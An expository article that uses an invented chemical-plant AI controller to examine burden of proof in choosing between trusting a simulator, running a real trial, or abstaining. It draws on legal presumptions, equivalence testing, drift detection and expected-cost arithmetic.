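# Burden of proof in choosing between a simulator and a real-world trial for risky actions

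## What the agent must decide, and what a burden of proof settles

A burden of proof is a rule that fixes which claim loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. In law, for example, a judge has to reach a decision even when the testimony conflicts. Engineers, doctors and the operators of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they consider an action that might do serious harm. They can study the action in a simulator or try it in the world on a small scale. The simulator is cheap and hurts nobody, but its predictions may be wrong. A trial gives direct evidence, but it may cause the accident everyone wanted to avoid. Often nobody can say for certain whether the simulator is good enough, so someone has to decide whether it is trusting the simulator or moving to a trial that needs justifying.

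### The plant and its three options

In an imaginary chemical plant, an AI controller manages the cooling of a reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and water running through a jacket around the vessel carries it away. For years the plant has run on a baseline policy, a cooling setting that its operators know to be safe. The controller is now considering a candidate policy, a new setting that would send less water through the jacket. This would save pumping energy and keep the reaction nearer the temperature at which it yields the most. But if the smaller flow cannot remove the heat fast enough, the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up, and it gives off still more heat. Chemists call this a thermal runaway, and it can burst a vessel.

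The controller has a simulator of the reactor. The word covers any model, from a single equation to a world model that a neural network has learned from data, that people or machines use to predict what an action would do without taking it. The controller can do one of three things:

- rely on the simulator, which means acting, or declining to act, on its verdict without a real trial;
- run a real trial, which means taking the action in the world, usually at limited scale, in order to learn its effects (at the plant, perhaps half an hour on the lower flow during a quiet shift, with operators at the panel and the emergency cooling ready);
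- abstain, which means neither relying on a favourable verdict nor running a trial. Waiting for more data counts as abstention, and so does asking a human engineer to decide.

The choice between the simulator and a real-world trial depends heavily on how good the simulator is, which can only be judged for a stated use. Fidelity is how closely a simulator's predictions match reality for a stated action, range of conditions and outcome. The plant's simulator may predict the average temperature over a day almost perfectly and still miss a brief hot spot near the vessel wall. It may also do well at the high flows that make up most of the plant's records but badly at the low flow under consideration, because slow-moving water picks up heat less efficiently. A simulator's validated range is the set of conditions under which someone has compared it with real data, and the new cooling setting may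 well lie outside that range.

No simulator matches reality exactly, but the gap matters only if it is material, meaning large enough to change the right decision. Suppose a simulator predicts a peak temperature that is a few degrees too low. The error is harmless if the predicted peak is far below the danger point, but if the predicted peak is just below it, the error makes an unsafe setting look safe. The same simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one decision and too inaccurate for another.

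### A favourable verdict and an adverse one

People who argue about simulators and trials often have different situations in mind, and their arguments about one situation do not apply to the others.

The first case is a favourable verdict, where the simulation shows the temperature staying within limits and the controller proposes to skip the trial and switch the plant over. An operator objects that the simulator leaves out mineral deposits that have built up in the cooling jacket. Her doubt is a reason for more caution, because if she is right and the controller goes ahead anyway, the runaway will happen at full scale, possibly on a night when nobody is watching the reactor closely. A trial would test the prediction before the full change.

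Now suppose the simulation shows a runaway, but the controller suspects a false alarm, perhaps because the simulator's builders chose a pessimistic figure for heat transfer. It proposes a short trial to find out. Here doubt about the simulator is a reason to take more risk. If the simulator is right, the trial may start the runaway. If the simulator is wrong and the controller leaves the setting alone, the plant loses some energy savings.

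Advice not to trust the simulator means holding back when its verdict is favourable and pressing on when it is adverse. A real-world trial after a favourable verdict replaces a larger exposure to risk with a smaller one, but a trial after an adverse verdict creates exposure where there would otherwise be none.

After an adverse verdict, a controller that relies on the warning and one that abstains both leave the valve where it is. But the controller that relies on the warning treats the question as settled, and the plant gives up the new setting, whereas the one that abstains leaves the question open, so the engineers may return to it when they have better data.

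### The necessity rule and the fidelity rule

Two rules compete to govern these choices. In their exact form they are:

- The necessity rule: an agent may run a real trial of an action only if someone has shown, to the required standard of proof, that the simulator is inadequate for deciding about that action.
- The fidelity rule: an agent may skip the real trial and settle the matter on the simulator's verdict only if someone has shown, to the required standard of proof, that the simulator is faithful for that action, under those conditions and for that outcome.

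A simulator is "inadequate" if a material gap exists and "faithful" if none does. For any given decision, exactly one of these claims is true, but the available evidence may not prove either.

| What the evidence establishes | Necessity rule | Fidelity rule |
|---|---|---|
| There is no material gap | No trial | Reliance allowed |
| There is a material gap | Trial allowed | No reliance |
| Neither | No trial | No reliance |

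If the engineers have shown that the simulator is faithful, both rules lead to the same conduct. The fidelity rule would still allow a trial, but the trial could not provide any information relevant to the controller's decision. The rules also lead to the same conduct if the engineers have found a material gap, because the necessity rule then no longer bans trials and the fidelity rule forbids the controller to act on the simulation alone. The rules differ only when the test results are mixed or nobody has run tests at the relevant flow.

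Even there, the two rules do not contradict each other logically. Both are prohibitions, and the "only if" in each sets a necessary condition for acting, not a sufficient one. An agent could obey both, though with inconclusive evidence it would then have to abstain. The practical conflict comes from conclusions that people add and that the rules do not imply. Someone who accepts the necessity rule tends to conclude that the simulator's answer must be accepted, since a trial is ruled out and the plant needs an answer. Someone who accepts the fidelity rule tends to conclude that the reactor must settle the matter, since the simulator cannot.

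The second of these slips matters more for safety. Suppose the engineers try to show that the simulator is faithful at low flow and fail. The controller may then no longer switch the plant over based on the simulation, but this doesn't give it permission to run a trial on the real plant. Whether a half-hour trial at the lower flow is acceptable depends on how fast the temperature could climb, whether the emergency cooling would stop the rise in time, and who would be near the vessel. Doubt about the simulator can even count against the trial, because the engineers would probably use the same simulator to work out how long a trial can safely last.

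Neither rule is always the more cautious one. If the simulator's verdict is favourable but the evidence is inconclusive, the fidelity rule keeps the plant on its old setting until someone learns more, while the necessity rule, with the usual addition, allows an untested setting to go live. If the verdict is adverse, the necessity rule keeps the reactor away from the predicted danger, while under the fidelity rule the prediction is not enough to settle the matter.

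### Production, persuasion, standard and presumption

Lawyers distinguish two burdens, which help to state more precisely what each rule demands. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a court to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party who carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production can shift between the parties during a case, but the burden of persuasion normally stays where it started. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In most civil suits, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

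Courts also use presumptions, which Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone satisfies a particular evidentiary burden.

One case illustrates all four. A passenger is injured on a train and sues the railway company for negligence. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used this example in "On Presumption" (1983), which *El derecho como punto de partida al concepto filosófico de presunción* (Matida, 2016) examines in detail. Once the passenger has shown the injury, the court presumes that the company was negligent. The company must then produce evidence, such as inspection records or the driver's testimony. If it produces none, the passenger wins. If it produces credible evidence of proper care, then on a common view the presumption no longer applies, and the passenger has to persuade the court that negligence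 is more likely than not.

Legal systems differ on that last step, and some presumptions shift the burden of persuasion. But Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, hold that a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. They add that defeating a presumption does not defeat the claim but resets the burden of proof, so the claim must then be argued on its merits. The company's inspection records do not prove that it took proper care on the day.

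The necessity rule in effect presumes that the simulator is adequate. When the operator points to the deposits in the cooling jacket, what she must show depends on which burden that presumption shifts. If it shifts only the burden of production, her observation may be enough to displace the presumption and make the simulator's quality an open question, even though she has not shown a material gap, since the deposits may be too thin to matter. If it shifts the burden of persuasion, she has to show that the deposits are thick enough to change the decision, which is much harder. A plant manager who writes "trust the simulator unless there is reason not to" into the controller's instructions has not said which of these he means.

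The standard of proof determines how often the choice between the rules makes any difference. Suppose, as a simplification, that one can express a standard as a probability *s*, so that a claim counts as proven when its probability exceeds *s*. Let *p* be the probability that the simulator is faithful for the decision at hand. Fidelity is proven if *p* > *s*, and inadequacy is proven if 1 − *p* > *s*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *s*. The evidence is inconclusive whenever

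1 − *s* ≤ *p* ≤ *s*.

With the ordinary civil standard, *s* = 0.5, this band shrinks to a single point, and the two rules differ only when the probability is exactly 50%. With *s* = 0.95, the band runs from 5% to 95%, and who bears the burden decides nearly every case in which people have any real doubt. Courts do not usually put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and the two rules need not use the same standard. Even so, who bears the burden matters more as the required level of proof rises.

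### Why a presumption may favour one side in advance

Ullmann-Margalit's article is the standard philosophical treatment of what can justify favoring one side before the evidence is in. She drew her material from law and looked for a general account of how people act on facts they have not established.

In her account, a presumption rule requires the person deciding to proceed as if Q were true, given that P is the case, unless or until that person has sufficient reason to believe that Q is false. For example, a court that knows a man has been missing for seven years (P) proceeds as if he were dead (Q). Matida stresses that on this account the rule neither requires nor entitles anyone to believe Q. A controller could therefore proceed as if its simulator were unfaithful, and ask for a trial or a human decision, even while estimating that the simulator is probably faithful.

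Rules of this kind have a specific use. As Godden and Walton summarise her view, they guide people who lack the information for a rational judgement, or have conflicting information, and who nevertheless need some answer before they can proceed. Someone who is under no such pressure can simply reserve judgement. The plant differs from a courtroom in this respect. A judge cannot send the parties home without a verdict, but the controller can usually leave the water flow as it is, and this makes abstention a more serious option than the legal comparison suggests. (Whether an agent that can calculate the expected cost of every option needs a burden of proof at all is a separate question.)

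The need for some answer does not show which answer to presume. That takes an independent justification, and Ullmann-Margalit offers three kinds.

The most obvious justification for a presumption is likelihood. A person missing for seven years is probably dead, so presuming death saves effort and produces fewer mistakes than the opposite presumption would. A similar argument supports a limited presumption at the plant. If the simulator's predictions have held up across its validated range, the controller can presume that the simulator is faithful (Q) when a setting lies within that range (P). The argument doesn't cover settings outside the range. Ullmann-Margalit also holds that likelihood alone doesn't justify a rule, because it amounts to good inductive advice, which would leave the person free to judge each case separately.

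She argues that a view about which mistake is worse turns advice into a rule. According to Matida, she regards this as the most important of the three. The presumption of innocence reflects a preference for acquitting the guilty over convicting the innocent, and it would stand even if most defendants were guilty. At the plant, which mistake is worse depends on the verdict. After a favourable verdict, wrongly trusting the simulator risks a runaway, while wrongly doubting it leads to a delay or a supervised trial, so the presumption should be against the simulator. After an adverse verdict, wrongly trusting it means losing some energy savings, while wrongly doubting it risks the runaway, so the presumption should be in favour of the warning. Deciding how bad and how probable the harms must be before a trial is worth its risk requires arithmetic.

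The remaining justification is procedural, and the railway passenger's case illustrates it. Ullmann-Margalit defends the presumption of negligence by asking which starting point "will help the game along best", not by claiming that railway companies are usually at fault. The railway keeps the inspection records and employs the driver, so making it present its evidence first brings out the facts sooner. Similarly, the people who built the plant's simulator know which equations they simplified and which months of data they fitted, and an operator on the night shift does not. This difference in knowledge is a reason to make the builders produce their evidence first, even if everyone expects it to be good, but a weaker reason to rule against them whenever the evidence remains balanced.

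Godden and Walton also hold that the standard for rebutting a presumption should depend on the reason for making it. If the engineers presume against the simulator only to start a discussion with its builders, a decent set of test results should be enough to rebut the presumption. They should ask for much more evidence if they presume against it because a mistake could burst the vessel.

Ullmann-Margalit held that considerations of likelihood are neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Engel (2021), in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, replies that this goes too far if it means that evidence plays no part in the justification. He points out that a court abandons the presumption of innocence because of evidence, and that nobody has a reason to regard a presumption as correct if it rests on decree alone. His objection applies at the plant. Because trials are expensive, a company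 could instruct its controller to presume that the simulator is faithful. The instruction would be easy to follow, but it would have no bearing on whether the simulator gets the temperature right.

Matida questions the structure of the rule, doubting that every presumption needs a triggering fact P. This matters in practice here because "presume fidelity within the validated range" gives the controller a condition to check before it relies on the simulator, which "presume fidelity" alone does not.

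Both sides may also find a presumption that suits them. Richard Whately, whose *Elements of Rhetoric* (1846) is the usual starting point for discussions of presumption, recognised a presumption against every change. But he also let the reformer answer with a counter-presumption that every restriction is in itself an evil, so its defenders must prove it necessary. Godden and Walton complain that Whately leaves common sense to decide which presumption outweighs the other. An engineer who wants to keep the old cooling setting can appeal to the presumption against change, and a colleague who wants the trial can reply that a ban on trials is a restriction. They cannot settle the dispute until they compare the grounds: the simulator's record at low flow, the damage that each mistake would do, and who holds the missing data.

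Alfred Sidgwick raised a more basic difficulty in 1884. A court has the authority to set presumptions and make a party lose for failing to meet a burden, but nobody has that authority in ordinary argument, where misplacing the burden only leaves a claim untested. A chemical plant falls between these cases. Its owner and safety regulator can write a rule into the controller's instructions and enforce it, and they can do so before anyone knows whether the next simulation's result will be favorable.

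## Failing to find a gap and showing that a simulator is faithful

If the plant's owner forbids the controller to rely on the simulator until someone has proved it faithful, the engineers need to know what would count as proof. They might compare the simulator's predictions with measurements from the reactor and run a standard statistical test for a difference. Failing to find one doesn't show that the simulator agrees with reality. Medical researchers have often made the mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none.

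### What a non-significant result leaves open

In a significance test, the P value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two things being compared did not differ. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if P is below 5%. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to the habit of calling clinical trials "negative" when P is higher, as if they had shown that the treatments work equally well. Usually the trials had only failed to find evidence of a difference, often because they were too small.

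One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although they reported a calculation that called for 1,800. This gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result even if a clinically worthwhile difference existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A test at the 5% level also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the trial's result was almost useless for telling whether the treatments differed.

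This trial was extreme, but small trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials with P above 10%, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Researchers continued to treat inconclusive results as evidence of no effect after Altman and Bland's warning. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticised researchers who had declared the removal of adenoids ineffective against ear infections, although their confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

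Altman and Bland recommend looking at the confidence interval, which shows how large a difference is consistent with the data. They also think the right default depends on the subject. They consider it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubt that a lack of evidence justifies inaction about a possible public health hazard.

### Making disagreement the hypothesis to reject

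Significance tests also give anyone who wants a simulator approved an incentive to collect less data. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, point out that a test of "no difference" is more likely to validate a model if the test has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Collecting less data lowers that chance. Robinson and Froese proposed starting from the opposite hypothesis, that the model is unacceptable, and validating the model only if the data reject it, which would "flip the burden of proof back onto the model". They demonstrated this on a forest growth model with a large database of field measurements.

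The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the procedure while working at the US Food and Drug Administration, and *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) describes it as the standard approach. At the plant it would work as follows:

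1. The engineers choose a tolerance, δ, before they look at the data. Suppose that the predicted peak temperature is 4 degrees below the danger point. An error of 4 degrees would then change the decision, so δ is 4.
2. They take as the hypothesis to reject that the average gap between measured and predicted peaks is at least δ in one direction or the other.
3. They measure the average gap *d* (measured minus predicted) and its standard error *SE*, and calculate *t*₁ = (*d* + δ)/*SE* and *t*₂ = (δ − *d*)/*SE*. A large *t*₁ is evidence that the reactor does not run more than 4 degrees cooler than predicted, and a large *t*₂ is evidence that it does not run more than 4 degrees hotter.
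4. They declare the simulator equivalent to the reactor only if both numbers reach the critical value, which is about 1.7 for 25 comparisons if each test uses the 5% level.

This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −δ and +δ. Suppose the reactor runs 1.5 degrees hotter than predicted on average, and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The two kinds of test then give different results as the data grows.

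| Comparisons | 90% interval for the average gap | Test of "no difference" | Equivalence test, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2.6 to 5.6 | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
| 25 | −0.2 to 3.2 | No significant difference | Equivalence shown |
| 400 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Significant difference | Equivalence shown |

With six comparisons, the ordinary test passes a simulator whose average error could be large enough to matter, but with 400 it fails the simulator over an error now known to be harmless. *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics* describes both failures and adds that such tests provide no principled place to state how much error the model's purpose allows. An equivalence test requires this tolerance to be stated at the start. Schuirmann insists that experts in the subject, not the statistician, should set it. For a simulator, this means basing the tolerance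 on what would make a gap material.

Checking the power of an ordinary test doesn't solve the problem. Drug companies used to test for no difference and then require an estimated power of at least 80%. Schuirmann shows that this method can reject a study for being more precise. With a tolerance of 20 units and an observed difference of 10, a study with a standard error of 6 counted as proof of equivalence, but one with a standard error of 2 did not. The two one-sided tests reverse both results.

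A failed equivalence test does not show that a simulator is inadequate. Schuirmann says that it leaves equivalence unproven and that a later study could still establish it. The textbook chapter *Equivalence testing* distinguishes evidence that an effect is practically zero, evidence that it is meaningfully different from zero, and inconclusive evidence. These match the three rows of the table that compared the necessity rule with the fidelity rule.

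The change of hypothesis has mattered in practice for the Forest Vegetation Simulator, which foresters use to project tree growth. *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model* (2007) reports that equivalence tests did not validate one regional version for prediction, though they usually supported the model's structure as a theory. The model overpredicted diameter growth by 14% but volume growth by only 2%, so its fidelity depended on the outcome being predicted. For the Lake States version, *Evaluating alternative implementations of the Lake States FVS diameter increment model* reports that the model failed the tests for all 30 of the most common tree species. Too little data can also cause a failure, but here the average error over ten years was almost 17%, which suggests that the model itself was inaccurate.

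An equivalence test on averages can still mislead. In the plant example, the average gap is well within the tolerance, but if the individual gaps follow a normal distribution, about three runs in ten would peak more than 4 degrees above the prediction. Some of that scatter might be thermometer error, but if the peaks really vary that much, the simulator is not safe to use for this decision. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* (2005) proposes a test that also compares individual predictions with individual observations. Where a single bad run could burst the vessel, counting the bad runs may be simpler.

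### How many clean comparisons are enough

Suppose the engineers improve the simulator, compare it with thirty runs of the reactor and find no material disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is *q*, the chance of *n* clean comparisons in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For thirty clean comparisons the bound is about 9.5%, so the simulator could still be materially wrong in almost one run in ten. The bound is roughly 3/*n* for *n* clean comparisons. To bring it down to 1% the engineers need 299, and for 0.1% they need 2,995. If they plan for one disagreement, they need 473 comparisons for the 1% bound.

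The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent and come from the conditions in which the controller will use the simulator. Thirty readings from one cool afternoon are closer to one comparison than to thirty. Three hundred comparisons with no disagreement at high flow give a bound only for high flow, but the candidate policy uses low flow. The bound also doesn't account for the severity of a disagreement, so the same 1% applies whether the result would be a ruined batch or a burst vessel.

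### How far a clean check should lower suspicion

The zero-failure bound ignores whatever the engineers knew beforehand. To include it, they can use Bayes' theorem. Let *g* be the probability of a material gap before the check, *w* the check's power, which is the share of gaps it would catch, and *f* its false alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability of a gap is

*g*(1 − *w*) / [*g*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)].

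Suppose the engineers start with a 10% chance of a gap and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check would catch 80% of gaps, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.2%. If it would catch only 5%, the chance falls only to about 9.5%, though both results would be reported as "no gap found".

A clean result is therefore evidence that the simulator is faithful, but its strength depends on how likely the check was to catch a gap if there was one. The engineers start out thinking the simulator is 90% likely to be faithful, which falls short of a 95% standard of proof. A clean result from the strong check raises this to 97.8%, while one from the weak check leaves it below 95%. A single clean result would meet the standard if the check caught at least 53% of gaps. Fifteen clean results from the weak check would also be enough if each had an independent 5% chance of catching the gap. But if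 the check always looks at high flow and the gap is at low flow, repeating the check will not reveal it.

If *w* and *f* are equal, the probability of a gap stays at *g*. The trial of 100 patients came close to this. So before anyone accepts a clean check as evidence, they should ask how often the check would come out clean if there were a gap. Engineers can estimate this by putting known errors into copies of the simulator and counting how many the check catches, but the estimate covers only errors that somebody has thought of.

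### Why watching the current policy may not help

A check can have zero power to detect a gap between a simulator and the real world, even when data arrive every day. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses an operator whose simulator may be out of date. Most of the team work in Amazon's supply chain group, and their examples are shops and vending machines.

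The operator manages many units in parallel. In each period, each unit has a visible state, such as the stock on its shelves, and the operator chooses an action, such as the size of the next order. Profit depends on the state, the action, and something that nobody records, such as current demand. The operator has fitted a simulator to historical data, computed the policy that does best in the simulator, and put that policy into use. Demand may then drift from its historical pattern.

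Suppose a shop orders ten items and sells all ten. The owner learns that the shop sold out but not whether twenty would have sold. Parikh and colleagues call a drift hidden if it makes some action the best one in a situation where the current policy doesn't take that action. A hidden drift is visible if data from the current policy are still enough to work out the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

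Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Actions at one unit do not affect the others.
- One mechanism links states, actions and the unrecorded variable to outcomes, and it is the same at every unit and in every period. Only the distribution of the unrecorded variable can drift.
- That distribution moves by at most a fixed amount per period, and similar states and actions have similar average outcomes.
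- The simulator was exactly right for the historical period.
- When the operator refits the simulator, each combination of state and action gets its update only from its own observations, which the refitted model treats as independent draws.

Some results also require that the units be statistically independent of one another, or that nothing has changed since the calibration.

Under the refitting assumption, the simulator keeps its old estimate for any action that nobody takes, however often the operator refits it. Parikh and colleagues construct a case with two actions to show how costly this can be. The current policy always takes the first action, whose outcome never changes. The second starts out worse by an amount Δ₀ but improves by *D* in every period in which the operator takes the first, so it catches up at time *T*₀ = Δ₀/*D*. Over a horizon *T*, the best plan fixed in advance beats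 the current policy by at least

*D*((*T* + 1 − *T*₀)/2)² − *D*/4.

With *D* = 1, the loss is about 2,500 if 100 periods remain after the crossing and about 10,000 if 200 remain. The operator sees nothing wrong during this time, because the simulator predicts the outcome of the first action perfectly.

This resembles an adverse verdict at the plant. If the simulator wrongly predicts a bad outcome at low flow, the controller will never use low flow, and years of accurate predictions at high flow won't correct the mistake. If a favourable verdict is wrong, an operator who puts the recommended action into use everywhere will soon collect data that reveal the error. Finding out this way is acceptable for the owner of a vending machine but not for the owner of a reactor.

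### The price of detection

The operator could occasionally try other actions to look for changes. Parikh and colleagues prove that this must have some downside. They compare two possible worlds that differ only in what happens at combinations of state and action that the current policy never reaches. The simulator is correct only in the unchanged world. Until someone tries one of those combinations, both worlds produce the same records. A detector's power therefore exceeds its false alarm rate by at most the probability that the operator tries at least one of them.

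If the world has not changed, the simulator was right to reject the action, so each try causes a loss. If that loss is at least *p*, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power must have an expected loss of at least 0.75*p* in the unchanged world. An operator can cap the expected loss, but this also caps the detector's power. If the limit is a tenth of *p* in total and the refitted model still matches the correct simulator, a detector with the same false alarm rate can have at most 15% power. If no expected loss is allowed, the power cannot exceed the false alarm rate, and a clean result does not make a gap any less likely.

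Another of their theorems shows that if the simulator is still correct, no strategy for collecting data has a higher expected value than following the simulator's own policy. But an operator with inconclusive evidence doesn't know whether the simulator is correct, so they can't use the theorem to conclude that a particular trial is unnecessary.

### The vending-machine study

To see when trials are worth running, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day the operator chose one of six order quantities for each machine, and demand was low, medium or high. They varied how fast demand shifted, how much of the shift showed up in the current policy's data, whether the shift affected two zones or all nine, and whether an unsold item was cheap or expensive.

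They compared several strategies with leaving the simulator's original policy in place. One, adaptation, only refits the simulator from the current policy's data, using a more powerful method that estimates the mix of demand levels from all the visited situations at once. Another runs planned experiments that randomise orders at a sample of machines, within a budget calculated with the simulator. Two others explore at every machine with no limit on the loss. The upper-confidence-bound method favours actions with little data, and Thompson sampling draws a random plausible version of the model and follows the best policy for it.

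The table gives each strategy's percentage gain or loss when mistakes are expensive. The first two columns are medians over five drift speeds, where the current policy's data does not show the rise in demand in the most affected area. The last column is for a single scenario.

| Strategy | Shift in two zones | Shift in all nine zones | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | +16.0 | +50.9 | +0.7 |
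| Planned experiments | +11.1 | +72.0 | −1.1 |
| Upper confidence bound | −5.4 | +34.8 | −26.4 |
| Thompson sampling | −42.4 | +49.7 | −94.7 |

When mistakes were cheap, no strategy gained more than about 4%, because the original policy already kept the machines nearly full. When mistakes were expensive and the shift affected two zones, adaptation did best, without running any trials. Experiments helped when the shift was broad. In those 25 scenarios, one of two experimenting strategies came first in 16 and Thompson sampling in 8, but only 10 and 6 of these leads, respectively, exceeded the 2% margin that the team treated as a tie. Where nothing had changed, experiments usually lost about 2% relative to adaptation, close to the simulator's estimate of 1.4 to 1.8%.

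The team also recorded how often each strategy went bankrupt, defined as having a negative balance for ten days in a row. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, with expensive mistakes and a shift in two zones, the upper-confidence-bound method went bankrupt in 86% of runs and Thompson sampling in 41%. The rate was about 12% for planned experiments and 7% for adaptation.

These results favour small planned trials over open-ended exploration, but the evidence is limited. The study used no real data, and the team chose some of the experimenting strategy's settings using nine of the 25 scenarios in each group. Experiments also had less of an advantage when demand kept reversing. In the 27-machine fleet, their lead over adaptation fell from 25% after a single shift to 2% when the shift reversed every 256 days.

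In the experiments, when many machines shifted and mistakes caused large losses, choosing tests at random from the same set worked about as well as choosing those with the highest simulated gain. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to test at all and for estimating the expected loss from each test. At the plant, a doubtful simulator is most dangerous when used for these loss estimates, because the real expected loss can exceed the estimate by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors at the tested actions. A limit on expected loss also does not rule out a rare disaster.

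### The circularity objection

The most direct evidence about an action comes from taking it. If no other evidence is acceptable, engineers who follow the fidelity rule must run the real-world trial before they can use the simulator in its place. The problem appears even worse under the zero-failure bound, which would require 299 low-flow trials without a failure.

Parikh and colleagues give the objection a precise basis. If no unit ever takes an action in a given situation, we can't work out its average outcome there from the records without further assumptions. The necessity rule has the reverse problem, because for an untried action, the trial that the rule bans may be the only way to show that the simulator is inadequate.

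Four sources of evidence other than a full trial of the same action each avoid the circularity in some cases, so the objection is not decisive.

The plant may have run at low flow before, perhaps when a pump failed. Records from those periods are direct evidence, and using them adds no risk. But the operators may have kept the flow low only on cold nights, which would make low flow look safer than it is. Parikh and colleagues show that this bias disappears if the analyst divides each outcome by the probability that the operators would choose that action in that situation. That probability must be known and above zero, and few plants record it.

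Data about other actions can also help if the engineers understand how the system works. If demand is a mixture of three levels and the operator knows how every order quantity performs at each, the results of a few quantities may be enough to work out the mixture, and so the results of the rest. In one part of the vending study, the results did not determine the mixture, but the remaining uncertainty was not material because the policy computed from the best estimate still matched the correct one in all 20 situations. This reasoning assumes that the performance at each level of demand is known. The equivalent at the plant would be to assume that the heat-transfer equations hold at low flow, which the operator who mentioned the deposits doubts. (NASA's engineers relied on a damage model outside its validated range when they assessed the space shuttle Columbia.) Some statistical procedures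 can also certify a candidate policy from data collected under a safe one, but they need overlap between the two policies or assumptions that replace it.

**Component tests.** The engineers can pump hot water through the vessel, without running the reaction, to measure how well the jacket cools at low flow. They can also measure the heat of the reaction in a laboratory, using a few grams of material. Both tests examine the conditions in dispute without risking a runaway, so this is probably the best reply for the plant. But a simulator can be wrong even if each of its components is accurate. The forest growth model usually passed when tested as a theory but still failed when tested as a predictor. At the reactor, slower water might make the wall hotter, and a hotter wall might collect deposits faster, an effect that neither test would show.

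It therefore helps to trace each component's errors through to the final prediction. *Accuracy and equivalence testing of crown ratio models* (Leites, Robinson and Crookston, 2009) did this for part of the Forest Vegetation Simulator. It tested the equations that estimate how much of a tree's height is crown, then assessed how errors in those estimates affected growth predictions. An engineer could do the same with the measured cooling rate to learn whether its error is large enough to move the predicted peak past the danger point.

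**Independent simulators.** A second team can build another simulator and compare the two without any risk. If the simulators disagree about low flow by more than the tolerance, at least one has a material error. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so it may not satisfy the necessity rule, but it is a good reason not to rely on either.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because two simulators often share equations, data or omissions. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a gap, and three quarters of possible gaps come from something both teams left out, such as the deposits. Comparing the simulators can catch at most a quarter of the gaps, so agreement lowers the chance to 7.7% at best. A third simulator with the same omissions would not lower it below that.

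The fidelity rule is meant to protect the plant from a dangerous trial, but a smaller or reversible trial may be less dangerous and still provide enough evidence. The engineers could lower the flow by 5%, compare the result with the prediction, and continue only if the two agree. Each step would extend the simulator's validated range a little. In the vending study, tests at a few machines also improved the orders at untested machines, because the two groups shared the same pattern of demand.

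A plant with one reactor has no such fleet. Small steps help predict the results of larger ones only if the outcome changes smoothly, and a thermal runaway begins at a threshold, so the last safe step may look much like the ones before it. A smaller vessel can also mislead because it has more surface per litre of contents and loses heat more easily, so it may stay cool at a setting that would overheat the full-size reactor. Short trials can miss slow effects such as the build-up of deposits. The engineers should use measurements of the emergency cooling, rather than the doubtful simulator, to decide whether they could reverse a trial in time.

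## How unequal harms decide when a real trial is worth its risk

Even a short trial with the emergency cooling ready could end in a runaway, so the engineers have to decide whether its result would be worth the risk. They can compare the expected losses from switching to the new setting without a trial, running a trial first, and keeping the old setting. The plant and its figures are invented, but the method works with any figures.

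### The expected cost of each option

Let *p* now stand for the probability that the new cooling setting is dangerous, given all the evidence, including the simulator's verdict. The best outcome is to get the benefit of the new setting without any harm, and this counts as a cost of zero. Measured against it, in some common unit:

- acting on a dangerous setting costs 1,000, because the reactor runs away at full scale;
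- abstaining costs 50 in lost savings, whether or not the new setting is dangerous;
- running the trial costs 8 in staff time and lost production;
- a trial of a dangerous setting does another 100 of harm on average.

The trial detects a dangerous setting 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the trial detects danger, the controller keeps the old setting; otherwise, it switches the plant to the new one.

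Acting untested has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, and abstaining costs 50. The trial costs 8 whatever happens. If the setting is dangerous, the plant also suffers the trial's harm, and then there is a 90% chance that it goes back to the old setting and a 10% chance that the trial misses the danger and a full runaway follows. The expected cost of trying first is therefore

8 + *p*(100 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 8 + 245*p*.

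| Probability of danger | Act untested | Trial first | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.5 | 50 | Act |
| 2% | 20 | 12.9 | 50 | Trial |
| 5% | 50 | 20.3 | 50 | Trial |
| 10% | 100 | 32.5 | 50 | Trial |
| 20% | 200 | 57 | 50 | Abstain |

Acting untested and running the trial have the same expected loss when 1,000*p* = 8 + 245*p*, which gives *p* = 8/755, or about 1.1%. Running the trial and abstaining have the same expected loss when 8 + 245*p* = 50, which gives *p* = 42/245, or about 17.1%. The controller should act untested when *p* is below about 1.1%, abstain when it is above about 17.1%, and run the trial in between.

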